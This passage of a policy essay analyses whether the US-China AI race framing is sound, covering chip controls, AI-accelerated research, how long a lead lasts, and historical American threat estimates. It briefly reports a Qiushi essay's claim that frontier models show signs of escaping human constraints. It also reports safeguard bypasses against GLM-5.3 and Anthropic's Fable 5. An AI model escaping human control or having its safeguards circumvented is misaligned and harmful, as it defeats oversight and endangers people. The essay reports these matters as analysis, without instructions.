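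Yet the same government had been preparing for some of the risks the Americans described, as The Straits Times also reported that month. The government's AI safety framework warned that AI might show a "self-accelerating trend". *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects many similar statements, including one about keeping AI from becoming "a runaway wild horse". MIRI wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, so it has a reason to look for encouraging quotations, but the quotations come from senior officials.

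The strongest warning appeared on November 16, 2026, in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. An essay under the byline Qing Yuan said that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. It said that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that people hadn't expected and could even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Eleven days later, *Qiushi*'s website repeated the passage word for word in a digest, which suggests that the editors stood by it.

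The essay weakens one argument for the USCC's proposal. Kuiken had responded to the worry about control by preferring an American owner, but the essay, published in the party's own journal, described a danger that would be the same whichever government owned the AI. It doesn't prove that Chinese leaders had decided against racing. Some readers took it as the journal's own opinion, and its author didn't ask anyone to slow down. Many American executives also believe that AI could kill everyone, yet they are building it as fast as they can.

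A few days after the essay, Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen and said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. China's official record of the meeting gave few details, so it is too early to know whether this will lead to anything.

### How defensive steps can start a race

A security dilemma arises when one government acts to protect itself and a rival, unsure whether the action is defensive, responds with measures of its own. Both can end up less safe, even if neither wanted a contest.

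Computer chips are the clearest example of this between America and China. After Washington cut off Huawei, the Biden administration imposed broader controls in October 2022 and 2023 on sales of advanced AI chips and the tools to make them. American officials said these controls protected national security. Chinese leaders concluded that relying on a country that could cut off their chips was a security risk. At a Politburo session on AI in April 2025, Xi called for a nationwide effort to achieve "self-reliance" and build an "independent and controllable" supply of hardware and software. MERICS describes this push for self-reliance as fairly recent, because earlier official documents called for international cooperation.

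Before 2023, Nvidia had at least 90 percent of the Chinese market for AI chips. By 2025, Chinese companies had nearly 41 percent, Chan told the House committee. He called China's chipmaking effort "a Manhattan Project-like program", the same phrase the USCC had used, but the Chinese program was for chips. He thought export controls had slowed Chinese AI in the short run but might speed up Chinese chipmaking in the long run.

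An American official could now take that program as proof that China wants to dominate AI, which would justify tighter controls. Those controls would then strengthen the case in Beijing for more factories. Each government would be responding sensibly to what it could see. Self-reliance in chips isn't a race to AGI, but a country that can make its own chips in large numbers could start such a race later with less to fear from Washington.

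AI makes this worse because its capabilities are hard to measure. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but there is no equivalent for AI models, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that tests of AI are often imprecise. Officials who can't measure a rival's strength are tempted to assume that a surprise is coming, as Kuiken recommended.

Proposals for restraint can also seem threatening. If an American proposes that both countries slow down, a Chinese official may suspect a trick to preserve the American lead. At the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain, the Chinese representative Wu Zhaohui insisted that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) interprets this as an implicit warning against restrictive rules. Meanwhile, Americans often tell Thompson they can't slow down because China won't.

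### Did American talk of a race make a difference?

The stronger accusation against the commissions is that their framing was a self-fulfilling prophecy, false at first but made true because people acted on it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that China may feel compelled to race if the American framing takes hold. American proposals and statements could have given Chinese officials plenty to worry about. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists the USCC's proposal, statements from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic that democracies should build AGI before authoritarian states do, and a White House plan with "Winning the Race" in its title.

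Some Chinese scholars rejected the framing. Su and Jia argued that comparing AI to nuclear technology hides real differences, and that thinking in Cold War terms ignores every country except America and China. Zhou wrote readily of a "model race" in which China was closing the gap, but he was describing competition between products, which is very different from the USCC's race to acquire AGI.

The order of events doesn't support a simple story in which American rhetoric came first. The Chinese chip fund dates from 2014, and the State Council issued its AI plan four years before the NSCAI's final report. Liang and Zhu both declared their interest in AGI before the USCC called for a race. The Politburo session on self-reliance came five months after the USCC's report, but it also came two and a half years after the first broad chip controls, and its theme fits a response to the controls much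 better. Writing in *Qiushi*, Qing Yuan also complained about Washington's actions rather than a commission's rhetoric, saying that repeated unilateral export controls and exclusive clubs of countries had eroded trust and made it harder to assess risks jointly.

This doesn't clear the commissions entirely, because the NSCAI had recommended controls on chipmaking equipment. If its arguments helped to persuade officials to impose them, the framing could have affected China through the policies it supported. To show that the American framing itself had moved China toward an AGI race, a historian would need better evidence than anyone has published so far:

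- Records of Chinese leaders discussing an American proposal and then changing their own policy. Memoirs or leaked minutes might supply these eventually.
- A change in what the government buys, from chips and adoption to one enormous training program. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests that intelligence agencies could track the electricity that data centers use, smuggled chips, and the most important laboratories and researchers. It also warns that Western observers have overestimated Chinese progress in the past.
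- New secrecy. If the best Chinese laboratories suddenly stopped publishing papers and releasing models soon after an American announcement, that would be a bad sign.
- A comparison with technologies that Americans have left alone. China has invested heavily in robots without needing an American ban to prompt it, which suggests that its own economic reasons are often enough.

A partial test came in December 2025, when the American government allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. If China's pursuit of self-reliance had been purely a reaction to pressure, it should have weakened once the pressure eased. But four months later Chan described chip factories planning to raise advanced production from 20,000 wafers a year to 100,000, and a five-year plan that called for "extraordinary measures" to overcome the controls. The most likely explanation is that Chinese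 leaders expected the American government to reverse its policy again. A government can't necessarily end a security dilemma by reversing the decision that started it, because the other side now knows what that government might do.

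## Would the first country to get there keep its lead?

The first country to get there probably wouldn't keep its lead just by being first. By late 2026 Chinese companies were matching strong American models within a few months of their release, and a lead that short is unlikely to be decisive by itself. The best reason to think a future lead might last is that AI has begun to speed up AI research, so a leader could pull away faster than others can follow. Neither commission developed that argument, and both mostly asserted that being first would matter for a very long time.

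A lead is decisive only if the rival can neither catch up nor resist, and a country can achieve one of these without the other. The length of a lead matters less than what the country can do before it ends. A country could have the best chess programs for fifty years and gain no power over anyone, or it could be ahead for only six months and use that time to disable its rival's armed forces.

### AI that speeds up AI research

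Recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, could widen a lead. If each round speeds up the next, a rival that starts a few months late could fall further behind every month.

The best evidence that this has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organization that tests advanced AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the investigators found that Anthropic's AI had improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI was probably most of the reason it was still improving that fast. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The estimated speedup ranges from about 1.3 to 3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).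 Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that the investigators considered most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

Cotra estimated how much help the researchers must be getting. Progress comes from both larger training runs and better methods, so if only the methods improve faster, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In a simple model where labor and experiments matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labor, so doubling it takes four times the labor and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra raised the estimate to about ten times because researchers make the easy discoveries first.

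These numbers are impressive, but they also show how the process could stall. If ten times the labor only doubles the pace, the next doubling will need far more labor. The process will keep accelerating only if each new model adds more research capacity than the growing difficulty of the work uses up. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent this, but Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

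For a country to gain a lasting lead this way, its rival must also fail to start the same process soon afterwards and fail to steal or copy the results. The commissions said almost nothing about any of these conditions, beyond the NSCAI's unsupported remark that advances in AI "build on themselves".

### Control of chips

A country that controls the supply of advanced chips can train larger models, run more experiments and put more copies of its AI to work. The United States has received about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022, compared with about 10 percent for China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI.

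The United States has seven times China's computing power, but at the end of 2026 the best Chinese model was only about three months behind the best public American ones. The extra computing power might produce a longer lead once AI does most of the research, because the United States could then run something like seven times as many AI researchers.

This advantage would last only if China couldn't make good enough chips itself, rent them abroad or smuggle them in, and if America's allies kept cooperating. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, by Rhodium Group, a research firm that studies China's economy, points out that American dominance in AI chips depends on manufacturers and sole suppliers across Asia and Europe. China can also apply pressure because it controls much of the supply of magnets, batteries and critical raw materials.

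The commissions' best evidence for a lasting lead concerned chips, especially the USCC's finding that Chinese chipmakers were about five years behind. But the USCC warned in the same chapter that computing power outside China could "leak" to Chinese users through the cloud. A five-year lead is also valuable, but a rival can still close it.

### A military or cyber breakthrough

A short lead could be decisive if it produced a weapon that the other side couldn't survive. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes two possibilities that worry analysts. Superintelligent AI might find all of a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or it might design a missile defense that nothing gets through. Either would prevent the rival from retaliating with nuclear weapons.

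After inventing such a technology, the leader would still have to build the sensors or interceptors, deploy them before the rival adapted, and trust them to work the first time, because a handful of surviving missiles could destroy the leader's cities. The political scientist James Fearon, whom the paper cites, argues that countermeasures could defeat these methods and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. The rival can change its submarines' routes or add decoys even if its AI is worse than the leader's.

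Cyberattacks need less construction, and recent experience with them is better evidence of how long a lead lasts. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated attacks on software without human help. The company limited access to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Within five months, the Chinese company Zhipu had released GLM-5.3, a model with similar abilities that anyone could download, according to Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests, depending on the method.

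Anthropic's researchers had a reason to stress the danger because the company competes with Zhipu. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a separate test in which GLM-5.3 turned unreleased security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The head start helped the defenders, but China soon had the technology too, and would have had it just as soon if the American government had spent those months attacking instead.

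The commissions did not describe a breakthrough of this kind. The NSCAI argued that AI would make armies faster and better informed, and the USCC listed Chinese military contracts. Both are reasons to expect that the side with worse AI would be at a disadvantage in a war, but it could still be very dangerous to attack.

### Economic lock-in

Lock-in occurs when customers depend on a supplier so heavily that switching would cost too much. The NSCAI commissioners had this in mind when they warned about Chinese online platforms. The USCC gave a better example in 2024. China's near monopoly on making batteries left American carmakers dependent on Chinese suppliers, and Chinese-made battery storage systems in American power grids created a possible security threat.

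Batteries are an odd example to use in arguing that the first country to develop a technology wins, though. American, British and Japanese scientists did much of the early work on lithium-ion batteries, and Japan's Sony brought them to market in 1991. China came to dominate the industry later by making them cheaply in enormous numbers.

AI models may be much easier to replace than battery suppliers. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, the programmer Simon Willison tried it with a command that works with any service using OpenAI's format (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Kimi cost half as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A bank that has built its software around one model would find it harder to switch than Willison did, but it wouldn't need to build a new factory.

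Customers also try to avoid lock-in when they expect it. Rhodium Group calls Washington's belief that America could "lock in" its advantage hubris. In 2026, Anthropic cut off every user of its Fable 5 model days after launch because someone had found a way around its safeguards, which raised an export control problem. Companies and governments abroad noticed that they could lose access suddenly, so models they could download and keep became more attractive. Lock-in would work only if they accepted that risk or had no good alternative, and Chinese companies were offering them alternatives for free.

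### How followers catch up

A follower avoids a lot of wasted effort because it already knows the goal is possible. It can learn some of the details from published papers and from researchers who change jobs. It can also use distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's answers. The new model gains much of the stronger one's ability at a fraction of the cost.

How much Chinese companies owe to distillation matters because American companies could partly block it. American security agencies, Anthropic and OpenAI have all accused Chinese developers of large-scale distillation. Moonshot says its earlier Kimi K3 improved because of original changes to the model's design. The Chinese commentator She Zongming (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, argues that K3.1 Pro is a counterexample to the accusation, since it appeared after the American companies had strengthened their defenses.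 This is only limited evidence for Moonshot, because the defenses may not have stopped all distillation and the company could have used answers it had collected earlier.

Espionage could end a lead even faster. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are stored in a file, and a spy who copies that file gets the result of years of work. But the thief still needs chips to run the model and skilled people to build the next version. A country that relied on theft would have to keep stealing, and would fall further behind whenever the leader's security improved.

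Companies also give their work away when they release open-weight models, which anyone can download, including foreign competitors and armies. In 2024 the USCC found that Chinese companies were building on American open-weight models. By December 2026 the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months ahead of the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, so Americans had more to gain from China's open-weight models than China had from theirs.

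China has caught up in other industries too. The USCC cited a *South China Morning Post* claim that China had met or exceeded 86 percent of the targets in its 2015 plan for ten advanced industries. Newspapers and governments can count targets generously, and catching up may be harder in AI than in electric cars. Still, this evidence fits poorly with the commissioners' claim, a few pages earlier, about how long a lead would remain useful.

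### Ding's case for spreading technology

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks it is usually a mistake to focus on which country gets there first. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he asked why some countries pulled ahead economically during three industrial revolutions. Ding argues that they were better at spreading general-purpose technologies, which have uses across the whole economy, whereas a common explanation is that they dominated the newest, fastest-growing industries. Spreading these technologies takes decades and depends more on large numbers of ordinary engineers than on a few brilliant inventors.

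- **Britain, from about 1780 to 1840.** France had excellent scientists and elite engineering schools. Britain had many more mechanics who could build, adapt and repair iron machines, and they carried mechanization from one trade to the next.
- **The United States, from about 1870 to 1914.** Germany dominated the new chemical industry and made most of the world's synthetic dyes, but America was the country that overtook Britain in productivity. Ding credits machine tools and interchangeable parts, which American factories used for everything from sewing machines to bicycles, and the many colleges that trained mechanical engineers.
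- **The United States and Japan, from about 1960 to 2000.** Japanese companies took the lead in consumer electronics and memory chips, but Japan did not overtake America. American businesses put computers to wider use, and American universities trained more people to program them.

If AI follows this pattern, a country could build AGI first and still gain less from it than a rival that was better at getting AI into hospitals, factories and government offices. China's government seems to take a similar view. Its "AI+" plan calls for AI agents, applications and devices to reach more than 70 percent of the economy by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030, though Rhodium Group calls the targets vague and hard to measure. But Ding has argued elsewhere that China is better at producing new technology than at spreading it, so his theory doesn't imply that China will win.

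Ding studies only three cases, and they have other possible explanations. Britain had cheap coal. America had a huge home market and abundant natural resources. Japan's growth also suffered from a property crash and an aging population. Ding compares his theory with rival ones and looks for the steps each would predict. This is better than matching winners with inventions, but he can't test how Britain would have done without cheap coal.

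His theory is also about long-term economic leadership, which may not matter in a short war. Germany's chemical industry didn't make it the world's richest country, but in the First World War it supplied poison gas and a way to make explosives without imported nitrates. A country that was slow to spread AI through its economy could still use it to build a dangerous weapon.

The most serious objection is that AGI, unlike steam engines and computers, could speed up its own adoption by teaching people to use it, rewriting a company's software and doing much of the engineering. Adoption might then take only a few years, and the country with the best AI might also spread it fastest. The NSCAI commissioners would presumably have raised this objection, since they rejected the comparison with electricity.

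Some evidence for Ding's side appeared in late 2026. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the length of tasks that benchmarks suggest AI can handle with data on real work at OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. If AI does so much worse on messy work in the companies that build it, an ordinary hospital will probably need a good deal of time and human help to use it. This could change quickly, but it hadn't yet.

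### How far behind was China?

On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best public closed models, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). People can use a closed model only through its developer. Raschka looked for the first closed model to match Kimi's score on an index that combines many tests. This was Claude Fable 5.1, which came out 64 days before Moonshot released Kimi's weights on November 4. The lag then grew by a day every day, and will presumably fall when the next strong Chinese model appears.

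This measures the gap between open and closed models, which differs slightly from the gap between China and America. Moonshot, a Chinese company, started selling access to Kimi on October 23, 12 days before it released the weights. Counting from that date, Moonshot was only 52 days behind.

Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in general ability between January and May 2026. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that GLM-5.3 scored as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an earlier study by the British government's AI Security Institute, compared slightly older Chinese models with closed ones and found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. All these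 lags are shorter than the estimates the USCC cited in 2024.

Chinese models may also be further behind than their scores on well-known tests suggest, because developers can train for a public test, deliberately or by accident. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, put the gap at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

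A three-month gap between public models could be longer once unreleased models are counted. Raschka warns that companies may have reached these scores earlier in private, and Mowshowitz argues that the recent acceleration at Anthropic shows up clearly only when its internal models are included. Chinese companies may also have better models in private, but with far fewer chips they probably can't build as many.

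### What three months is worth

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR that the length of task AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). They measure a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and count a model as able to do tasks of a given length if it succeeds half the time.

With task length doubling every 3.6 months, a three-month lag is 0.83 of a doubling, so the leader's AI can do tasks about 1.8 times as long as the follower's (2^0.83). A lag of 6.5 months is about 1.8 doublings, which makes the leader's tasks 3.5 times as long. If the leader's AI could do tasks that take a person 27 hours, a follower three months behind could do 15-hour tasks, and one 6.5 months behind could do tasks of nearly 8 hours.

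This is only a rough illustration, because the lags and the doubling time come from different tests. The factor also doesn't show how much harder the leader's tasks are. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, though the task lengths could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

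Even a perfect measurement wouldn't show whether a lead was decisive. A factor of 1.8 could matter enormously if breaking into a rival's missile command took 20 hours of skilled work, because only the leader's AI could do it. But even a factor of 3.5 could matter very little if the most important tasks took 2 hours or 2,000, because either both countries could do them or neither could. The follower might also split a long task into shorter ones, or have people work alongside its AI. And the leader would still have to turn what its AI can do into something its rival couldn't withstand.

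Faster progress makes the same delay more valuable:

| Time for task length to double | Factor for a 3-month lag | Factor for a 6.5-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 7.2 months | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 3.6 months | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| 1.8 months | 3.2 | 12 |
| 1 month | 8 | about 90 |

The table assumes that the follower stays the same number of months behind, which is reasonable if it mainly copies the leader and copying takes a fixed time. If the follower instead uses AI to speed up its own research as much as the leader does, the leader's task length could stay 1.8 times the follower's. With task length doubling every 1.8 months, the follower would then be only a month and a half behind.

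The leader does best if it alone speeds up. Suppose it starts three months ahead and progresses twice as fast as before, while the follower continues at the old pace. After a year, the gap would be 15 months of progress at the old pace, a factor of about 18. Raschka's method would show a lag of only seven and a half months, because it measures how long the leader took to cover that ground. The follower, at its own pace, would need 15 months to reach the level the leader had at the end of that year.

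That would begin the kind of lead the commissioners had in mind. It depends on the leader keeping its methods, its models and most of the world's chips to itself for the whole year. The program the USCC proposed had no protection against theft, so it might have produced fast progress without keeping it secret.

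## How accurate were earlier American warnings about a rival's lead?

American warnings about rivals have a poor record, with errors in both directions. Officials overestimated Germany's atomic bomb project during the Second World War and the number of Soviet long-range missiles around 1960. In between, they underestimated the Soviet atomic bomb project, which produced a bomb about four years earlier than they expected. In 1998 a commission warned that North Korea could soon have missiles able to reach American territory, but North Korea took 19 years to get them.

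Both sides of the argument about AI use this history. The USCC chose the Manhattan Project as its model, and Garrison Lovely responded the same day by citing the "missile gap", the false belief that the Soviet Union was far ahead of the United States in missiles.

### The fear of a German bomb

The Manhattan Project began as a race against Germany. American scientists feared in 1942, with reason, that the Germans would get a bomb first. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of atoms that makes a bomb possible. According to HistoryNet, the Germans had also started uranium research two years before the Americans, and they quickly rebuilt a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, which is used in reactors, after the Allies damaged it. *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013), a history of American atomic intelligence, recounts that as late as September 1944, American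 agents learned that a Belgian mining firm had shipped more than 1,000 tons of refined uranium to Germany during the occupation.

All this showed that Germany had ability and interest, but not that it had a large bomb program, and it didn't have one. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, the Germans had concluded by late 1942 that an attempt to build a bomb would probably fail. They continued their research but never built an industry around it.

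Washington took about two more years to find out. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had a team called the Alsos Mission follow the Allied armies across Europe. In late November 1944 its members reached Strasbourg, where several German nuclear physicists had been working. The captured physicists revealed very little, but Samuel Goudsmit, the team's chief scientist, concluded from their letters and memos that the Germans were "about as far as we were in 1940". In August 1944 they still hadn't produced a self-sustaining chain reaction, which the Americans had done almost two years earlier. Goudsmit soon convinced Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American wartime science.

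The Manhattan Project continued anyway, and by the middle of 1944 it was costing about $100 million a month. By then its leaders already thought Germany might surrender before a bomb was ready, which would make Japan the likely target. Houghton notes that American intelligence had never taken the possibility of a Japanese bomb seriously, because Japan seemed to lack the uranium, industry and physicists needed to build one.

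For about eight months before the first atomic bomb test in July 1945, the Americans were not racing anyone they knew of. They still had a war to win, which was a reason to finish the bomb, but it wasn't the reason they had started. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left when he learned that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, but hardly anyone followed him.

In the comment that Lovely reprinted in Obsolete, Gwern said the project's leaders should have asked at this point what they would do once the Soviet Union and everyone else wanted a bomb too. By then, Gwern wrote, the original rationale was "an outright propaganda lie". That is too harsh on people who had sincerely believed the rationale until that winter, but the question was a good one. Similarly, the USCC's commissioners did not say in their proposal what discovery about China would be a reason to stop.

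### Four years with a monopoly

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, so the American monopoly lasted just over four years. American intelligence agencies, scientists and political leaders had generally agreed that the earliest probable date was 1953.

Houghton blames complacency more than Soviet secrecy. After the war, the government dismantled the organization that had investigated the German bomb program and rebuilt it slowly because officials assumed they had years to spare. With little information from inside the Soviet Union, analysts based their estimates mainly on guesses about what the Soviets could do. Those estimates were reassuring, so nobody felt much pressure to get better information.

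The Soviets also got secrets from at least three people at the Manhattan Project's Los Alamos laboratory: Klaus Fuchs, David Greenglass and the teenage physicist Ted Hall. According to *Why spy?* by the historian Alex Wellerstein (2015), Groves's security staff read mail and listened to telephone calls there but caught none of them. Historians disagree about how much time the spies saved the Soviets, but a common guess is a year or two.

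The Soviet atomic bomb is the best historical example for people who worry about a Chinese surprise. Officials who felt safe expected it about four years too late, and their sense of safety kept them from correcting the mistake. But the example also counts against the view that getting to AGI first would settle the contest. The United States was the only country with the most powerful weapon ever made, and it still couldn't keep the Soviet Union from getting one without starting a war, which Harry Truman didn't want to do.

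### The Gaither Committee and the missile gap

In 1957 the Eisenhower administration asked a panel of outside experts how best to protect civilians in a nuclear attack. The panel became known as the Gaither Committee, after its first director, H. Rowan Gaither. More than 90 people contributed, and the panel delivered its top secret report on November 7, a month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1976) reprints the report with a critical foreword.

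The panel mainly warned about intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could fly from one superpower to the other. Its members thought the Soviet Union would probably have a "significant" ICBM force by 1959 and the United States probably would not. Soviet missiles could then destroy American bombers on the ground. The members wrote that the risk would be unacceptable "if we fail to act at once".

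The 1957 Gaither report proposed spending about $44 billion over five years, when the whole defense budget was $38 billion a year. Some $19 billion would strengthen the nuclear forces, partly by raising the planned initial force of ICBMs from 80 to 600. The rest would pay for fallout shelters and air and missile defenses. The panel admitted that the government had "too few solid facts" about what the Soviets could do.

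The panel didn't predict how many ICBMs the Soviets would have. The intelligence agencies did, and their numbers fell sharply:

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM force around 1961 |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 missiles possible between mid-1960 and mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 launchers probable by mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers in place |
| October 1963, looking back | Four launchers for the first type of ICBM, all at one complex |

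The first three rows come from CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), an internal review, and the last from an intelligence estimate that the State Department published. The count in the last row is slightly incomplete because it leaves out launchers at the Soviet test range. Even against the high figure of 25, the February 1960 estimate was at least five times too large.

American analysts knew more about how Soviet missiles performed than about how many there were. In February 1961 Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates office, drafted a note on the evidence for the agency's director. Kent felt on "reasonably firm ground" about the missile's range and performance because the United States could monitor test flights. The evidence on production and deployment was "fragmentary and equivocal", and he would have preferred to give no numbers, but he felt he had no choice because the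 threat was so serious.

The analysts also decided that a lack of firm evidence of missile sites didn't mean there were none. This was sensible while they could see very little of the Soviet Union, but it made the estimate hard to correct. In April 1960 a working group of analysts reported that the only operational ICBM site was the test range, which contradicted the official estimate. The estimate had changed little by the time John F. Kennedy was elected that November, after using the missile gap against the Republicans in his campaign.

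New intelligence, including satellite photographs, settled most of the argument in 1961. Air Force intelligence still put the number of Soviet launchers at about 50, according to the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, the September 1961 estimate. The other agencies now thought that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to build only a few of their first ICBMs, which were powerful but cumbersome, and wait for a better model. The Americans had correctly judged that the Soviets could build ICBMs and wanted many of them, but had missed the decision to wait.

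The danger to America's allies was real all along. The same estimate put the number of Soviet medium-range missile launchers at 250 to 300, most of them within range of Western Europe, and new evidence supported that number. Soviet ICBMs came later, and by October 1963 American analysts expected more than 200 ICBM launchers by mid-1964.

The Gaither Committee relied on briefings from the intelligence agencies, so its report did not independently confirm what they believed. The CIA's *Review of the Gaither Report* (1957) found that the panel's picture of Soviet strength was substantially the same as the one the agency's director had given a Senate subcommittee. The panel had added comparisons with American forces and a timetable of danger. Its ninety experts started from the same weak evidence, so their agreement did not show that they were right.

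Eisenhower adopted little of the program beyond a slight increase in defense spending. Kennedy got more money for nuclear forces, including many programs the panel had wanted, though not for large-scale shelters. His administration later admitted that the gap had never existed. According to the 1976 foreword, the American buildup had produced "a dynamic arms competition" instead of stability. It's hard to know how much of the later Soviet buildup was a response to it, since Soviet leaders already wanted several hundred ICBMs, according to American estimates.

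### The Rumsfeld Commission

Congress created the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States in the defense authorization act for fiscal 1997. Many Republicans thought the intelligence agencies were too relaxed about the threat. In 1995 the agencies had predicted that before 2010 no country other than the established nuclear powers would have a missile able to reach the 48 contiguous states. Donald Rumsfeld, a former defense secretary, chaired the commission, and Republicans chose six of its nine members.

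The Rumsfeld Commission's members had access to classified information and six months to work. Congress asked them only to assess the threat, not to recommend a response, as the Arms Control Association noted. In their *Report of the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat* (1998), they said they were unanimous about the danger but still disagreed about what to do. Their agreement is more impressive than the USCC's vote on AGI because nobody had to accept a program to sign. Richard Garwin, a physicist who doubted that national missile defense would work, also signed.

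The central forecast in the Rumsfeld Commission's *Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States* was that North Korea and Iran could inflict major destruction on the United States "within about five years of a decision" to acquire the means, and Iraq within ten. The report added that the United States might not know for several years that a country had made such a decision.

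The report came out on July 15, 1998. On August 31 North Korea launched a three-stage rocket, the Taepo Dong-1, over Japan. It failed to put its small satellite into orbit, but the third stage surprised American intelligence. Supporters thought the launch had proved the commissioners right. At an event that the Heritage Foundation's *The Growing Ballistic Missile Threat* records, a speaker said the ink was "hardly dry" when events began to confirm the report. (The speaker's examples included the Indian and Pakistani nuclear tests, which had taken place two months before it.)

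The launch made the report much more influential. According to Thielmann's *Rumsfeld Reprise?*, the intelligence agencies began in 1999 to count a new missile as a threat from its first test flight rather than from the day a military could rely on it. They also gave more prominence to what "could" happen than to what was likely. The government spent far more on missile defense, and in 2002 it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited such defenses since 1972.

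Greg Thielmann checked the forecast on its fifth anniversary, in 2003. None of the three countries had tested an ICBM, or even a missile with half an ICBM's range. He called the report "spectacularly wrong about its principal premise". Thielmann wasn't a neutral judge, because he had worked in the State Department's intelligence bureau, which had publicly dissented from the more alarming estimates, but he was right that no ICBM test had taken place in those five years.

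The later record is more favorable to the commissioners. North Korea tested a nuclear device in 2006, put a satellite into orbit in 2012 and successfully tested its first ICBM in July 2017. Iran put a satellite into orbit in 2009 but had still not tested an ICBM 25 years after the report, and Iraq never came close to testing one. In testimony that Iran Watch reproduces, a witness for the commission had cut the estimate of how long Iraq would need to build an ICBM from ten years to five because UN inspections were likely to end, but Americans who searched the country after the 2003 invasion found no ICBM program.

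The commissioners were therefore right about the direction of North Korea's program and wrong, at least by implication, about its speed. Their forecast can't be proved wrong, because its five years began with a decision that outsiders might not detect. It was excellent if Kim Jong Un ordered an ICBM in 2012, but off by 14 years if his father had ordered one by 1998. The 1995 prediction that the commissioners had set out to correct was better on timing, since North Korea had no working ICBM in 2010, but a government that relied on it would still have had to prepare for one in 2017.

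### What carries over to AI

Kent's distinction between what a weapon can do and how many a rival has decided to build is also useful for AI. Analysts in 2026 can often judge Chinese AI's abilities better than Kent could judge a Soviet missile's, because they can download the best open-weight models and test them. They know much less about unreleased models, or about whether Xi Jinping has approved a large AGI program. If an American commission cites a good Chinese model as evidence of such a program, it repeats the inference from test flights to 500 missiles.

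Michael Kuiken's argument that America should always expect to be surprised by China also resembles the reasoning behind the missile gap warnings. The Soviet bomb, which surprised America, shows why he might be right. But analysts in 1960 estimated what the Soviets were building and revised their figures when better evidence arrived. The USCC published no estimate of when China might reach AGI that could be revised in the same way.

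Some of the advice in these reports was good even though the forecasts were bad. The Gaither Committee wanted better warning radar and bombers that could take off within minutes, which would have made sense against a much smaller Soviet force. Hundreds of extra missiles were harder to justify without a missile gap. Similarly, protecting American AI laboratories against theft is worth doing whether or not China is racing to build AGI, while a crash program to beat China to it depends heavily on the claim that China is racing.

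These cases can't be used to estimate how likely a warning about China is to be false, because there are too few of them and people remember them for their dramatic mistakes. Satellite photographs helped correct the missile estimates, but they would reveal much less about an AI project. The United States discovered its error in 1961, in time to revise its estimates. If AI greatly speeds up its own development, a government that has misjudged its rival may have much less time to find out.

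### Baird's call for a new commission

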